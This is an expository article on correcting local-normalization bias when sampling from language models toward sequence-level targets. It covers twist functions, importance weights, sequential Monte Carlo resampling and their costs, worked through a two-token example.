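# Correcting local-normalization bias in language model sampling: learned value functions, importance weights and twisted sequential Monte Carlo

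## Why sampling token by token misses a sequence-level target

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Almost all large language models in use today are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, and a sampler draws one. This repeats until the sampler draws an end-of-text token.

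People often want a language model's finished text to have a particular property, such as being a database query that parses or an answer that scores well with human judges. The common shortcut is to adjust the next-token probabilities at every step in favour of that property, rescale them to sum to one, and sample. The output then tends to have the property, but some texts turn up far too often and others far too rarely compared with the distribution the user had in mind. This error is called local-normalization bias. The remedies, which come mostly from statistics, include weighting finished samples, choosing among them by a score, and copying or discarding unfinished ones during generation. All of them require extra computation.

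Write x = x₁x₂…xₙ for a complete text, with the end-of-text token as xₙ, and p0 for the unmodified model, known as the base model. Then

p0(x) = p0(x₁) · p0(x₂ | x₁) · p0(x₃ | x₁x₂) · … · p0(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over texts, so the factorization itself loses nothing. One technicality is that some of the probability can go to texts that never end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) constructs a two-symbol model in which every next-symbol distribution sums to one, yet the finite texts together receive only a third of the probability. A limit on length prevents this, and the formulas below assume one.

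### Targets defined on whole texts

The distribution one wants to sample from is the target, σ. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it as the base model multiplied by a potential φ, a non-negative score on the complete text:

σ(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p0(x′) · φ(x′) over all complete texts x′

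The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The product p0(x) · φ(x) is easy to compute for any single text, but computing Z requires a sum over every text the model could produce, so we normally know σ only up to this constant.

Suppose first that we have two models, pA and pB, and want texts that are likely under both. The target is proportional to pA(x) · pB(x). This fits the formula with pA as the base model and pB(x) as the potential.

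A reward tilt sets φ(x) = exp(β · r(x)), where r(x) is a reward, for instance one learned from human preference judgements, and β controls the strength of the tilt. Developers commonly formulate the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training as maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the exact solution to this problem is a tilted distribution of this form. Reinforcement learning trains a new model to approximate this distribution, while the methods described here aim to sample from it without changing the base model.

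With a hard constraint, φ(x) is 1 if the text is valid and 0 otherwise, and σ is the base model conditioned on validity. Drawing complete texts from the base model and discarding the invalid ones samples from σ correctly. But Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that the fraction that survives can be extremely small when the constraint is complex, which is why people adjust the tokens one at a time instead.

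### What dividing at every step does

Let s stand for a partial text, a for a candidate next token, and sa for the partial text with a appended. A token-by-token sampler assigns each candidate a non-negative score g(a | s). In the product case this is pA(a | s) · pB(a | s). Under a hard constraint it is the base probability if the token keeps the text valid and zero if not. The sampler then divides by the local normalizer

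L(s) = Σ g(a | s), summed over all next tokens a

and draws from the result. Suppose the scores are well chosen, in the sense that multiplying them along a complete text gives exactly the unnormalized target score p0(x) · φ(x). The probability q(x) with which the sampler actually produces the text is then

q(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Λ(x), where Λ(x) = L(∅) · L(x₁) · L(x₁x₂) · … · L(x₁…xₙ₋₁)

and ∅ is the empty text. The target has the same numerator over a different denominator, so the ratio of the two is

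q(x) / σ(x) = Z / Λ(x)

Z is the same for all texts, but Λ(x) depends on the partial texts the sampler passed through to reach x. The two distributions agree only if Λ(x) is the same for every text with positive target probability, in which case it must equal Z. Otherwise the sampler produces texts with a small Λ(x) too often and texts with a large Λ(x) too rarely. Blondel and colleagues make the same comparison in logarithms, in which an autoregressive model subtracts a sum of log-normalizers collected along the path, while a globally normalized model subtracts a single constant.

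For the hard constraint, L(s) is the share of the base model's probability that falls on permitted tokens. Suppose two valid texts are equally likely under the base model. At one step in the first text, only 1% of the probability is on permitted tokens, while at every other step in both texts, all of it is. The masked sampler divides by L(s) at each step, so it produces the first text a hundred times as often as the second. The low L(s) was strong evidence that the first text would continue in an invalid way, and dividing by L(s) removes that evidence from the sampling probabilities.

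In the product case, L(s) measures how much the two models agree on the next token, and it is large when both concentrate on the same token and small when they disagree. Token-by-token sampling therefore gives too much probability to texts that pass through disagreements, which is roughly the opposite of what a product should do. In the reward tilt, if the reward arrives only once the text is complete, there is nothing to multiply in until the last step, so every earlier token comes from the unmodified base model. The reward then influences only the choice of the final token, which usually matters least.

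Lowering a model's sampling temperature has the same defect. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between locally and globally normalized versions of such adjustments. It samples from the global version with a Markov chain that proposes a complete text and either accepts it or keeps the previous one.

### Label bias

The problem first drew attention as label bias in sequence labelling, where a program assigns a tag, such as a part of speech, to each word of a sentence. The usual references are Bottou (1991) and Lafferty and colleagues (2001). *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) explains the mechanism. Probabilities must sum to one at each step, so when few continuations are available, each tends to receive a high probability. A locally normalized model thus favours early decisions that lead to states with few continuations,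 regardless of the merits of those decisions. A state with many continuations has the same effect if one of them is much more likely than the rest, because the bias depends on the entropy of the continuations rather than their number.

Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, turned this into a statement about which distributions a model can represent at all. Their example has two sentences. The words "a b c" should receive the tags A B C, and the words "a b e" the tags A D E. The word b is ambiguous until the next word arrives. Now take a locally normalized model that scores each tag using only the words up to that point. At b it has identical information in both sentences, so its probabilities for the tags B and D add up to at most one. It follows that

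p(A B C | a b c) + p(A D E | a b e) ≤ 1

and the model cannot be nearly certain of the right answer on both. A globally normalized model whose scores have exactly the same restriction can be. If it tags b wrongly, the next word produces a low score, and no division at that step wipes the low score out. In the other direction there is no gap, since any locally normalized model becomes a globally normalized one if one takes its log-probabilities as scores. Hence the globally normalized class is strictly larger. Smith and Johnson had proved the theorem in 2007 for a narrower form of scoring function, with an example that they credited to Michael Collins.

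Letting the model read a few words ahead does not fix the problem. With a lookahead of k words, repeating the ambiguous b another k times recreates the counterexample. The effect also appeared in experiments on dependency parsing, the task of finding the grammatical links between words. When Andor and colleagues removed all lookahead features, the globally normalized parser remained almost as accurate as their best model, while the locally normalized one lost more than ten percentage points.

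The theorem applies only when the scores ignore part of the input. A local model that reads the whole input before its first decision can represent any conditional distribution, as Andor and colleagues note. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) studied neural models that do read the whole input in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*. The two classes are then equally expressive in theory, but Goyal and colleagues still measured an advantage for global normalization when training accounted for an inexact search procedure. Their explanation is that in a locally normalized model the probabilities of a bad partial output's successors must still sum to one, so those successors keep competing with the successors of a good one.

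φ depends on text that has not been generated yet, and the adjusted scores lack information about that text. Label bias in the sense of the 2016 theorem is not the obstacle, because a modern language model has its whole prompt from the start.

### The exact next-token rule

Cotterell and colleagues prove that every distribution over texts has a locally normalized form by constructing it. The prefix probability of s is the total probability of all texts that begin with s. The probability that token a comes next after s is the prefix probability of sa divided by that of s. Multiplying these ratios along a text cancels everything except the text's own probability.

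Applied to σ, the construction gives the rule that a token-by-token sampler ought to follow. The prefix probability of s under the target is p0(s) · ψ⋆(s) / Z, with

ψ⋆(s) = Σ p0(c | s) · φ(sc), summed over all completions c

Zhao and colleagues call ψ⋆ the optimal twist function. It is the expected potential of the finished text if the base model continues from s. The exact rule is then

σ(a | s) = p0(a | s) · ψ⋆(sa) / ψ⋆(s)

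In words: take the base probability of the token, multiply by the expected potential of everything that could follow it, and normalize. The optimal twist satisfies a recursion,

ψ⋆(s) = Σ p0(a | s) · ψ⋆(sa), summed over next tokens a

which starts from ψ⋆(x) = φ(x) on complete texts and works backwards. At the empty text it returns Z. The recursion also explains why this rule escapes the bias. It makes the probabilities σ(a | s) sum to one without any further division, and along a complete text the intermediate twists cancel in pairs, leaving p0(x) · φ(x) / Z.

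ψ⋆ takes a different form in each of the three cases. Under a hard constraint, it is the probability that the base model, sampled without the constraint, will finish with a valid text. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reaches the same conditional through Bayes' rule. Masking replaces this probability with 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance of a valid ending gets the same weight as a safe one. In the product case, ψ⋆ contains the overlap between the two models' distributions over entire continuations, whereas the local rule uses only their overlap on the next token. For the reward tilt, log ψ⋆ divided by β is the soft value function from reinforcement learning, an estimate of the reward still to come, and the recursion is the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues derive that equation directly from the chain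 rule, along with a one-to-one correspondence between globally normalized models and autoregressive ones.

So an autoregressive model can in principle represent any target, but the right conditionals are hard to compute. The number of completions to sum over grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. Recursions of this kind often take little compute because many paths lead to the same state, so one calculation can be reused for all of them. Here each partial text is its own state, reached by only one path, so the backward pass can't reuse calculations. The sum can be computed exactly for hidden Markov models, which summarize the past in one of a limited number of states, and Dang and colleagues use one as a rough substitute for the language model when they look ahead.

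Training a better network does not always remove the computational difficulty. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) concludes that autoregressive models, which spend only polynomial time on each next symbol, cannot model distributions whose next-symbol probabilities are hard to compute. This is consistent with the correspondence of Blondel and colleagues, which concerns arbitrary functions, in effect lookup tables of unlimited size. Neither result rules out a good approximation for a particular target. In practice, one learns or guesses an approximate twist ψ and then corrects for its errors.

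### Weights, particles and resampling

Importance sampling is the basic correction. Draw N complete texts from some convenient distribution q, the proposal, and give each the importance weight

w(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x)

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, provided q gives positive probability to every text that σ does. Picking one of the N texts with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from σ, and the approximation improves as N grows. If the proposal is the locally normalized sampler described above, the weight is Λ(x), the product of the local normalizers. The sampler already computes these normalizers to draw its tokens, so keeping a running product is enough to tell how over- or under-represented each text is.

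Knowing the weights does not make them useful. When a few are much larger than the others, most of the samples contribute almost nothing. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when a single text carries all the weight. If one text out of a hundred weighs as much as the other 99 together, and those 99 are equal, the ESS is just under 4. Long texts make matters worse, because each token contributes another factor to the weight and the spread tends to build up.

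Reranking also generates complete texts before choosing among them, but it chooses by a sequence-level score that need not be an importance weight. Best-of-n, its simplest form, keeps the text with the highest score. This may well suit a user who wants a good text, but best-of-n generally does not return texts with the probabilities that σ assigns them.

Both approaches spend the full cost of generation on texts that may have been hopeless after ten tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves the correction into the generation process. It grows N partial texts, the particles, in parallel. At every step it draws a next token for each particle from the proposal, and computes an incremental weight

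wₜ = [p0(a | s) / q(a | s)] · [ψ(sa) / ψ(s)]

where ψ is any positive score on partial texts, and φ takes the place of ψ(sa) at the last token. Then it resamples: it draws N particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Heavy particles get several copies, light ones tend to disappear, and generation continues from the survivors. Some implementations resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold. Without any resampling the procedure reduces to importance sampling.

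Multiplying the incremental weights along a text cancels the twists, as in the exact rule, and leaves p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x), up to the constant ψ(∅). A poor ψ therefore does not change the distribution to which SMC converges as the number of particles grows. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate of Z also stays unbiased for any twists. With a limited number of particles, though, the quality of ψ matters a great deal, because a score that is too low early on can permanently eliminate a partial text that would have ended well. Twisted SMC is the variant in which ψ approximates ψ⋆ and so takes the final potential into account before the text is complete. Earlier SMC work on language models had mostly used scores based on the current token or a few tokens ahead.

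The proposal can be chosen separately from the twist ψ. The base model works as a proposal but needs many particles. For a given ψ, drawing tokens in proportion to p0(a | s) · ψ(sa) minimizes the variance of the incremental weight. With the optimal twist, this proposal is the exact next-token rule, all weights are equal, and one particle is enough.

To say how far a sampler remains from its target, the literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm):

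KL(q ‖ σ) = average of log(q(x) / σ(x)) over texts drawn from q

It is zero only if the two distributions coincide, and it depends on the order of its arguments. KL(q ‖ σ) is large when the sampler produces texts that are rare under the target. KL(σ ‖ q), with the average taken over texts from the target, is large when the sampler misses texts that the target contains. A sampler that returns one excellent text over and over can look respectable in the first direction and terrible in the second, and Zhao and colleagues recommend the second for detecting training methods that have lost part of the target. For the locally normalized sampler the ratio Z / Λ(x) gives both directly:

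KL(q ‖ σ) = log Z − average of log Λ(x) under q

KL(σ ‖ q) = average of log Λ(x) under σ − log Z

Both expressions contain log Z, and the second also requires samples from the distribution that is hard to sample. So for a realistic model, we can only estimate or bound these divergences.

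## Four corrections worked out on a two-token example

With only four possible texts, we can compute log Z by hand, along with the divergences that are intractable for a real language model. Suppose models A and B produce texts of exactly two tokens. The first token is a or b, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. The second token is x or y. After b, both models give x a probability of 0.9 and y 0.1. After a, model A still gives x 0.9 and y 0.1, while model B gives x 0.1 and y 0.9. The target is the normalized product of the two models, with A as the base model and B's probability for the whole text as the potential.

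| Text | A | B | Product | Target | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| ay | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| bx | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| by | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The products for the complete texts add up to Z = 0.25. Under the target, 18% of texts begin with a and 82% with b. The token-by-token sampler begins with each half the time, because the two first-token products are both 0.25 and don't reflect the disagreement at the second token. After a, the products for x and y are 0.09 and 0.09, which sum to 0.18. After b, they are 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82. Choosing the first token correctly requires these two sums, the local normalizers, but the sampler computes one of them only after making that choice and uses it only to normalize the second-token probabilities.

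Given the first token, the local rule samples the second from the correct distribution, because no tokens follow it and the local and exact rules coincide. The error is therefore entirely in the first token, with KL(q ‖ σ) = 0.263 nats and KL(σ ‖ q) = 0.222 nats.

### Weighting the finished texts

The importance weight of a text is the product of its local normalizers, which is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 if it begins with a and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 if it begins with b. The common factor of 0.5 doesn't affect comparisons, so the weights can be simplified to 0.18 and 0.82. In a large sample, half the texts begin with a, and they account for 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.82) = 18% of the total weight, which is the correct share. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 71 for every 100 texts.

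The average weight estimates Z. With two samples, it is 0.09 if both begin with a, 0.25 if one does, and 0.41 if neither does, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean of these estimates is 0.25, which equals Z, although half of all runs produce estimates far from it. Zhao and colleagues extend this to SMC by treating an entire run, including every token drawn and every particle copied, as one large importance sample.

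The logarithm of the estimate, however, averages 0.13 nats below log Z over the same three cases. By Jensen's inequality, its average can't exceed log Z, and *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes this negative bias as typical of both importance sampling and SMC.

### Choosing one text out of N

The natural way to get a single text from a weighted set is to generate N texts and pick one at random in proportion to weight. For N = 1 the weights have no effect, so half the results begin with a. For N = 2, if both texts begin with a (probability 1/4), the result does too, whatever the weights. If only one does (probability 1/2), it is picked with probability 0.18. If neither does, the result begins with b. The probability that the result begins with a is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.34. For N = 4, the same calculation over five cases gives 0.246.

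So the estimate of Z is unbiased, but the selected text is biased because selection divides each weight by the run's total weight, which is itself random. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that the approximation to the target is biased at any finite N and converges as N grows. In this example, the excess probability of a shrinks roughly as 0.19/N for large N. For SMC in general, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* bounds the KL divergence from the distribution of one selected sample to the target by C/N, where C depends on the problem.

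Chan and colleagues also use a bound that links the two kinds of error. The KL divergence from the selected text's distribution to the target is at most log Z minus the average log estimate. For N = 2, this bound is the 0.13 nats found above, and the true divergence is 0.073 nats. In practice log Z is unknown, so the bound can't be computed. But log Z is the same for every sampler with the same target, so a higher average log estimate means a smaller bound.

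Best-of-n can score each sample by the product in the table. This product is proportional to the target probability, so best-of-n returns bx whenever bx is among the n samples. The table below gives the probability that the chosen text begins with a, which should be 0.18.

| Texts generated | Chosen in proportion to weight | Best-of-n by target score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
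| 4 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.004 |

Best-of-n passes the right value between two and four texts and continues past it, until in the limit it returns bx every time. Taking the text with the highest importance weight instead would make texts that begin with a disappear slightly faster, but bx and by would stay in the proportions in which the sampler produced them, because their weights are equal.

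A sampler that always returns bx has KL(q ‖ σ) = −log 0.81 = 0.211 nats, which is better than the uncorrected token-by-token sampler's 0.263. Its KL(σ ‖ q) is infinite because it never produces the other three texts.

### Resampling after the first token

Suppose four particles have drawn a, a, b and b. Once both models have computed their probabilities for the second token, the sampler can multiply the two probabilities for each possible token and add up the products, which gives the particles weights of 0.18, 0.18, 0.82 and 0.82 before any second token is drawn. If it resamples at this point, on average 0.72 of the four new particles begin with a and 3.28 with b. Each particle then draws its own second token, so two copies of a may still become ax and ay. Resampling after the second draw would produce copies with identical text and gain nothing, because the weights do not depend on which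 second token is drawn.

A particle picked at random from the resampled set begins with a in 24.6% of runs, as before. With only one decision to correct, SMC is weighted selection done one token earlier. It also adds a little noise, because the resampled set approximates the target less well than the weighted set does. Any benefit from SMC has to come from later tokens.

### A twist on the first token

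The remaining correction supplies the missing information before the first draw. With A as the base model, the optimal twist is the expected value of B's probability for the finished text, which is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 after a and 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41 after b. Only the ratio matters, so 0.18 and 0.82 work equally well. Drawing the first token in proportion to base probability times twist gives a with probability 0.18 and b with probability 0.82, which removes the bias. Every finished text then has the same weight, 0.25. *Graphical model inference* (2019) states the general result for SMC that, with optimal twists, the estimate equals Z with probability one.

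Nobody knows the exact values for a real model, so suppose the twist is only roughly right, 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. The sampler now begins with a 30% of the time, which is closer to the target than 50% but still wrong. The weights, 0.15 for texts that begin with a and 0.293 for the others, correct the remaining error as the sampler generates more texts. Selecting one of two texts in proportion to these weights gives a with probability 0.23, and selecting one of four gives 0.20, compared with 0.34 and 0.25 without the twist. If the sampler discards the weights, the probability of a stays at 0.30 however many texts it generates.

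### Twenty copies in a row

One wrong decision out of two tokens is easy to repair. To see what length does, string 20 independent copies of the example together into a text of 40 tokens, in which both models treat each pair as if the text had just begun. Divide each weight by Z to put it on a common scale. Each pair then contributes a factor of 0.36 if it begins with a and 1.64 if it begins with b. The average of these factors is 1 and the average of their squares is

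(0.36² + 1.64²) / 2 = 1.4096

which is the relative second moment of the weight per pair. The pairs are independent, so for the whole text the second moment is 1.4096²⁰, or about 959. The relative variance of the estimate of Z from N texts (its variance divided by Z²) is then 958/N. With 100 texts it is 9.6, so the standard deviation is three times the quantity being estimated.

Now resample after each pair. The estimate of Z becomes a product of 20 averages, one for each pair, and every average runs over all N particles. In this chain the averages are independent of each other, so the relative variance is

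(1 + 0.4096/N)²⁰ − 1

At N = 100 this is 0.085. Each pair's noise is divided by N before it is multiplied into the rest, whereas plain importance sampling multiplies the 20 factors first and divides by N at the end. For large N the formula is close to 20 × 0.41/N, which grows in proportion to the length.

A twist changes the second moment itself. With the rough values 0.3 and 0.7, the second moment per pair falls from 1.41 to 1.069. Over 20 pairs this compounds to only 1.069²⁰ ≈ 3.8, so the relative variance is about 2.8/N without resampling. If the exact values are swapped by mistake, with 0.82 for a and 0.18 for b, the second moment per pair rises to 3.78.

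| Twist (a, b) | Second moment per pair | Relative variance at N = 100, weights only | The same with resampling after each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 9.6 | 0.085 |
| Rough (0.3, 0.7) | 1.07 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Swapped (0.82, 0.18) | 3.78 | 3.5 billion | 0.73 |
| Exact (0.18, 0.82) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the rough twist, resampling only halves the variance, because the twist leaves little to correct. With the swapped twist, resampling greatly improves a very poor estimate, but the variance is still almost nine times what it is with no twist. Twists learned from data can perform anywhere between these rows.

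### How many samples plain weighting needs

Variance is a pessimistic guide to the number of samples, because a few enormous and very rare weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replaced it with the KL divergence from target to proposal. They showed that a sample of about

N ≈ exp(KL(σ ‖ q))

is both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation, provided that the logarithm of the weight is concentrated around its mean under the target. More precisely, write L for the divergence and ρ for the ratio σ/q. With N = exp(L + t) samples, the average absolute error in the estimated expectation of a function f is at most

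‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ > L + t/2) )

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target, and P is also a probability under the target. With N = exp(L − t) samples, they bound the probability that the estimate of Z comes anywhere near its true value, and that bound shrinks as t grows.

One of their examples is the chain of 20 pairs in different notation. The number of pairs that begin with b follows a binomial distribution with success probability 0.82 under the target and 0.5 under the sampler. The KL divergence is 20 × 0.222 = 4.4 nats, and exp(4.4) is about 84. The variance criterion requires more than 900 samples to bring the relative variance down to one. The exponential of the KL divergence never exceeds the relative second moment of the weights, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between them has no limit, because the variance can be infinite while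 the KL divergence is finite.

The figure of 84 is only a rough guide. In the chain, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2.6 nats under the target, so one standard deviation either way puts the threshold anywhere from about 6 to about 1,100 samples. The error bound is also loose. Reducing its first term to 0.1 takes t = 9.2, which means 10,000 times as many samples as the threshold, and Chatterjee and Diaconis state that they did not try to find the best constants. The result is more useful for showing that the threshold grows exponentially with the divergence. With 200 pairs instead of 20, the divergence is 44 nats and the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ texts.

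These numbers arise because a typical text from the token-by-token sampler has ten pairs that begin with a, while a typical text from the target has three or four. Texts with at most four such pairs make up 72% of the target, but the sampler produces one only about once in 170 attempts, so a run of 100 texts misses them altogether 55% of the time. The weights in such a run look fairly even, which is misleading, because the heavy ones have not appeared. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance observed in the sample. The effective sample size has the same weakness because it depends on the same spread of observed weights.

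Long sequences do not always require many importance samples. Another of their examples is a small case of constrained decoding. A path on a grid takes 2n steps, each up or to the right, and must end at the opposite corner, so it needs exactly n of each. The sampler tosses a fair coin at every step until it reaches the top or right edge, and the remaining steps are then forced. This masked sampler over-produces paths that hit an edge early, but its divergence from the uniform target grows only with the logarithm of n. Importance sampling therefore needs only about √(πn)/4 samples, which is 14 for a path of 2,000 steps. The local normalizers stay at 1 for nearly the whole path and the bias builds up only near the end, whereas in the chain every pair adds 0.222 nats.

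### When resampling stops the exponential growth

The chain is the best case for resampling, because each pair's weight is known before the next pair begins. Suppose instead that all 20 a-or-b tokens come first, followed by the 20 corresponding x-or-y tokens, with the same probabilities. For the first 20 steps, every local normalizer is 0.5, so all particles have equal weight and resampling has no information to use. The weights become informative only after all 20 choices have been made. Resampling can then copy some of the N strings of choices and drop others, but it cannot create a new one, and the relative variance is again at least 958/N. The change of order does not affect a twist, because the exact values 0.18 and 0.82 still make every draw correct.

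General theorems assume that this kind of delayed consequence does not occur. In *Stability properties of some particle filters*, Whiteley (2011) studied hidden Markov models, in which each observation depends only on the current hidden state, and proved that the relative variance of the estimate of Z after n steps is at most a constant times (n + 1)/N. His conditions require the process to keep being drawn back towards a central region, and they limit how much any single observation can reveal about the state within that region. Earlier proofs needed strong mixing assumptions, roughly that the process can move from any state to any other with comparable probability. Under either set of assumptions, the distant past stops mattering. These guarantees do not directly apply to a language model, because it conditions on every token so far, and a variable named on the first line of a program can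 decide whether the last line is valid.

*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* illustrates the same dependence numerically, using a sequence model in which one parameter sets how strongly each observation depends on earlier states. With 20 particles and 100 steps, the estimate of log Z is accurate at modest settings of this parameter but varies widely and comes out too low at high ones. In a related test with ten particles, increasing the length from 10 to 40 steps lowered the samples' average log-probability per step from −2.76 to −9.86 without resampling, but only from −2.47 to −2.77 with it.

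For text, then, the benefit of resampling depends on how soon a bad choice shows up in the weights. The intermediate scores, and so the twist, determine this.

### Shared ancestors

Resampling keeps the number of particles constant but reduces the number of distinct histories. Even when all weights are equal, drawing 100 particles with replacement from a set of 100 leaves out 37 of them on average. Each copy then draws its own later tokens, which restores variety there, but its early tokens stay fixed, so every round leaves fewer distinct openings.

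In the chain, two particles have the same parent in any one round with probability about 1.41/N. After 20 rounds, the chance that two final texts inherited their first pair from the same ancestor is about 25% with 100 particles and about 95% with ten. Over a longer text, all N particles end up with the same opening. This is usually called path degeneracy. For state-space models, the wider class that includes hidden Markov models, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* cites a bound showing that the common ancestor is on average at most on the order of N log N steps back.

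This does no harm if only one text is picked from the final set. It is a problem when the whole set has to represent the target, for instance to offer a user ten different answers or to estimate how often a good text begins with a. If all ten texts share one opening, they provide only one observation of how good texts begin.

The simplest remedy is to resample less often, commonly only when the effective sample size drops below N/2. A better twist makes this happen less often, so it preserves diversity as well as reducing variance. Without a twist, the effective sample size falls below N/2 about every third pair. With the rough twist it takes 11 pairs, which means one round of resampling in the whole text, and with the exact twist it never happens.

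Another remedy is systematic resampling, which makes the copying less random. It uses a single random number to place N evenly spaced points along the cumulative weights, so if all the weights are equal, each particle survives exactly once. According to *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, it can fail to converge for some orderings of the particles, although in many cases it does slightly better than the alternatives.

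Another option is to rewrite the duplicates. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) regenerates the last few blocks of tokens in low-reward copies, then accepts or rejects each new version with a Metropolis–Hastings test, which leaves the chosen distribution unchanged. This restores variety near the end of the text but requires extra generation. The opening can change only if the rewriting reaches back that far.

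### Forward passes and memory

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of a model to obtain the next-token distribution for one partial text. The token-by-token product needs one pass per token through each of the two models, or 80 for the chain of 40 tokens. Every method that generates N texts needs N times as many passes, whether it weights the texts, picks one, takes the best or resamples along the way. Calculating the weights adds almost no computation. If the texts come from model A alone, model B can score each finished text in a single parallel pass, but the weights will usually be more uneven. A separate reward model adds N evaluations at the end.

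Methods that use the same number of passes per text need very different numbers of texts. In the chain, plain weighting needs about 9,600 texts and 770,000 passes to reduce the relative variance of the estimate of Z to 0.1. Resampling after each pair needs 86 particles and 6,880 passes. Adding the rough twist reduces this to 15 particles and 1,200 passes, not counting the compute used for the twist, and the exact twist would need one particle and 80 passes.

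The methods also differ in memory use. A transformer caches intermediate results for every token it has processed to avoid recomputing them. Independent texts can be generated one after another, with one cache per model in memory at a time, or in parallel on several machines that never communicate. SMC must hold all N particles at once, because resampling compares them, and it must copy or share caches whenever it duplicates a particle. Particles with common ancestors share the same opening, so an implementation that stores each shared opening only once needs much less memory than N full caches.

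A twist can influence the draw of the next token only if it supplies a value for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues build their twists so that these values can be summed over the whole vocabulary at each step, which keeps the proposal practical. At the last token, the true potential may require a call to a different network, so they draw from an approximation and put the true potential into the weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a value function that scores one partial text at a time would need 50,000 calls per step. Drawing from the base model and using such a function only in the weights is more practical, because it takes only one call per particle per step.

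Twists can also be estimated without training. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues generate J continuations of a partial text and average their rewards, correcting for the distribution that generated the continuations. If they did this for every particle at every token, through to the end of a 40-token text, ten particles with four continuations each would need 31,200 passes through the base model for the continuations, compared with 400 for the particles themselves. They therefore work in blocks of tokens with a limited horizon, and estimate future rewards only for the low-reward duplicates they are about to rewrite.

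## Learned twist functions tested on small language models

A sampler that estimates its twist from simulated continuations has to simulate new ones for every text it generates. The alternative is to train a network once to predict the average potential of the continuations from the partial text alone. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tried this on two small language models. They also compared twists with trained policies, models that learn to produce the target distribution directly. Later work on learned twists for text has largely built on their formulation.

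### Intermediate targets and the twist-induced proposal

A twist ψ defines one intermediate target for every length t:

πₜ(s) = p0(s) · ψ(s) / Zₜ

Here s is a partial text of t tokens, p0(s) is the probability that a text generated by the base model begins with s, and Zₜ is the sum of p0(s) · ψ(s) over all partial texts of t tokens. At full length, φ replaces ψ, so the last target is σ. If ψ is the optimal twist, πₜ is exactly the distribution of the first t tokens of texts drawn from σ.

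The incremental weight from the first section, [p0(a | s) / q(a | s)] · [ψ(sa) / ψ(s)], is the ratio of two successive unnormalized targets, divided by the probability of drawing the token. After each token, the sampler records the average of the N weights and then resamples. The product of these averages is the sampler's estimate of Z.

Zhao and colleagues call the proposal that minimizes the variance of this weight the twist-induced proposal:

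q(a | s) = p0(a | s) · ψ(sa) / Σ p0(b | s) · ψ(sb), summed over all tokens b in the vocabulary

To see why it does so, fix a partial text s. For any proposal that covers the vocabulary, the average weight over the draw of a is Σ p0(a | s) · ψ(sa) / ψ(s), because q(a | s) cancels. The proposal therefore affects only the spread around this average. The spread is zero if every token leads to the same weight, which requires q(a | s) to be proportional to p0(a | s) · ψ(sa). The weight is then

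wₜ = Σ p0(b | s) · ψ(sb) / ψ(s)

and no longer depends on the token drawn. The optimal twist satisfies a recursion that makes this ratio exactly 1, so the weight measures how badly ψ violates the recursion at s. Before the last token, any remaining variance comes from differences between the particles' openings.

The proposal is optimal only for a sampler that resamples after every token. If the sampler resamples every c tokens instead, computing the best proposal requires summing over all c-token continuations, which is usually infeasible.

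The estimate of Z stays unbiased even with a poor twist because each recorded average weight estimates the ratio Zₜ / Zₜ₋₁, and the intermediate constants cancel when these ratios are multiplied. Resampling keeps the estimate unbiased because it copies each particle, on average, in proportion to its weight, and the recorded average retains the overall scale of the weights.

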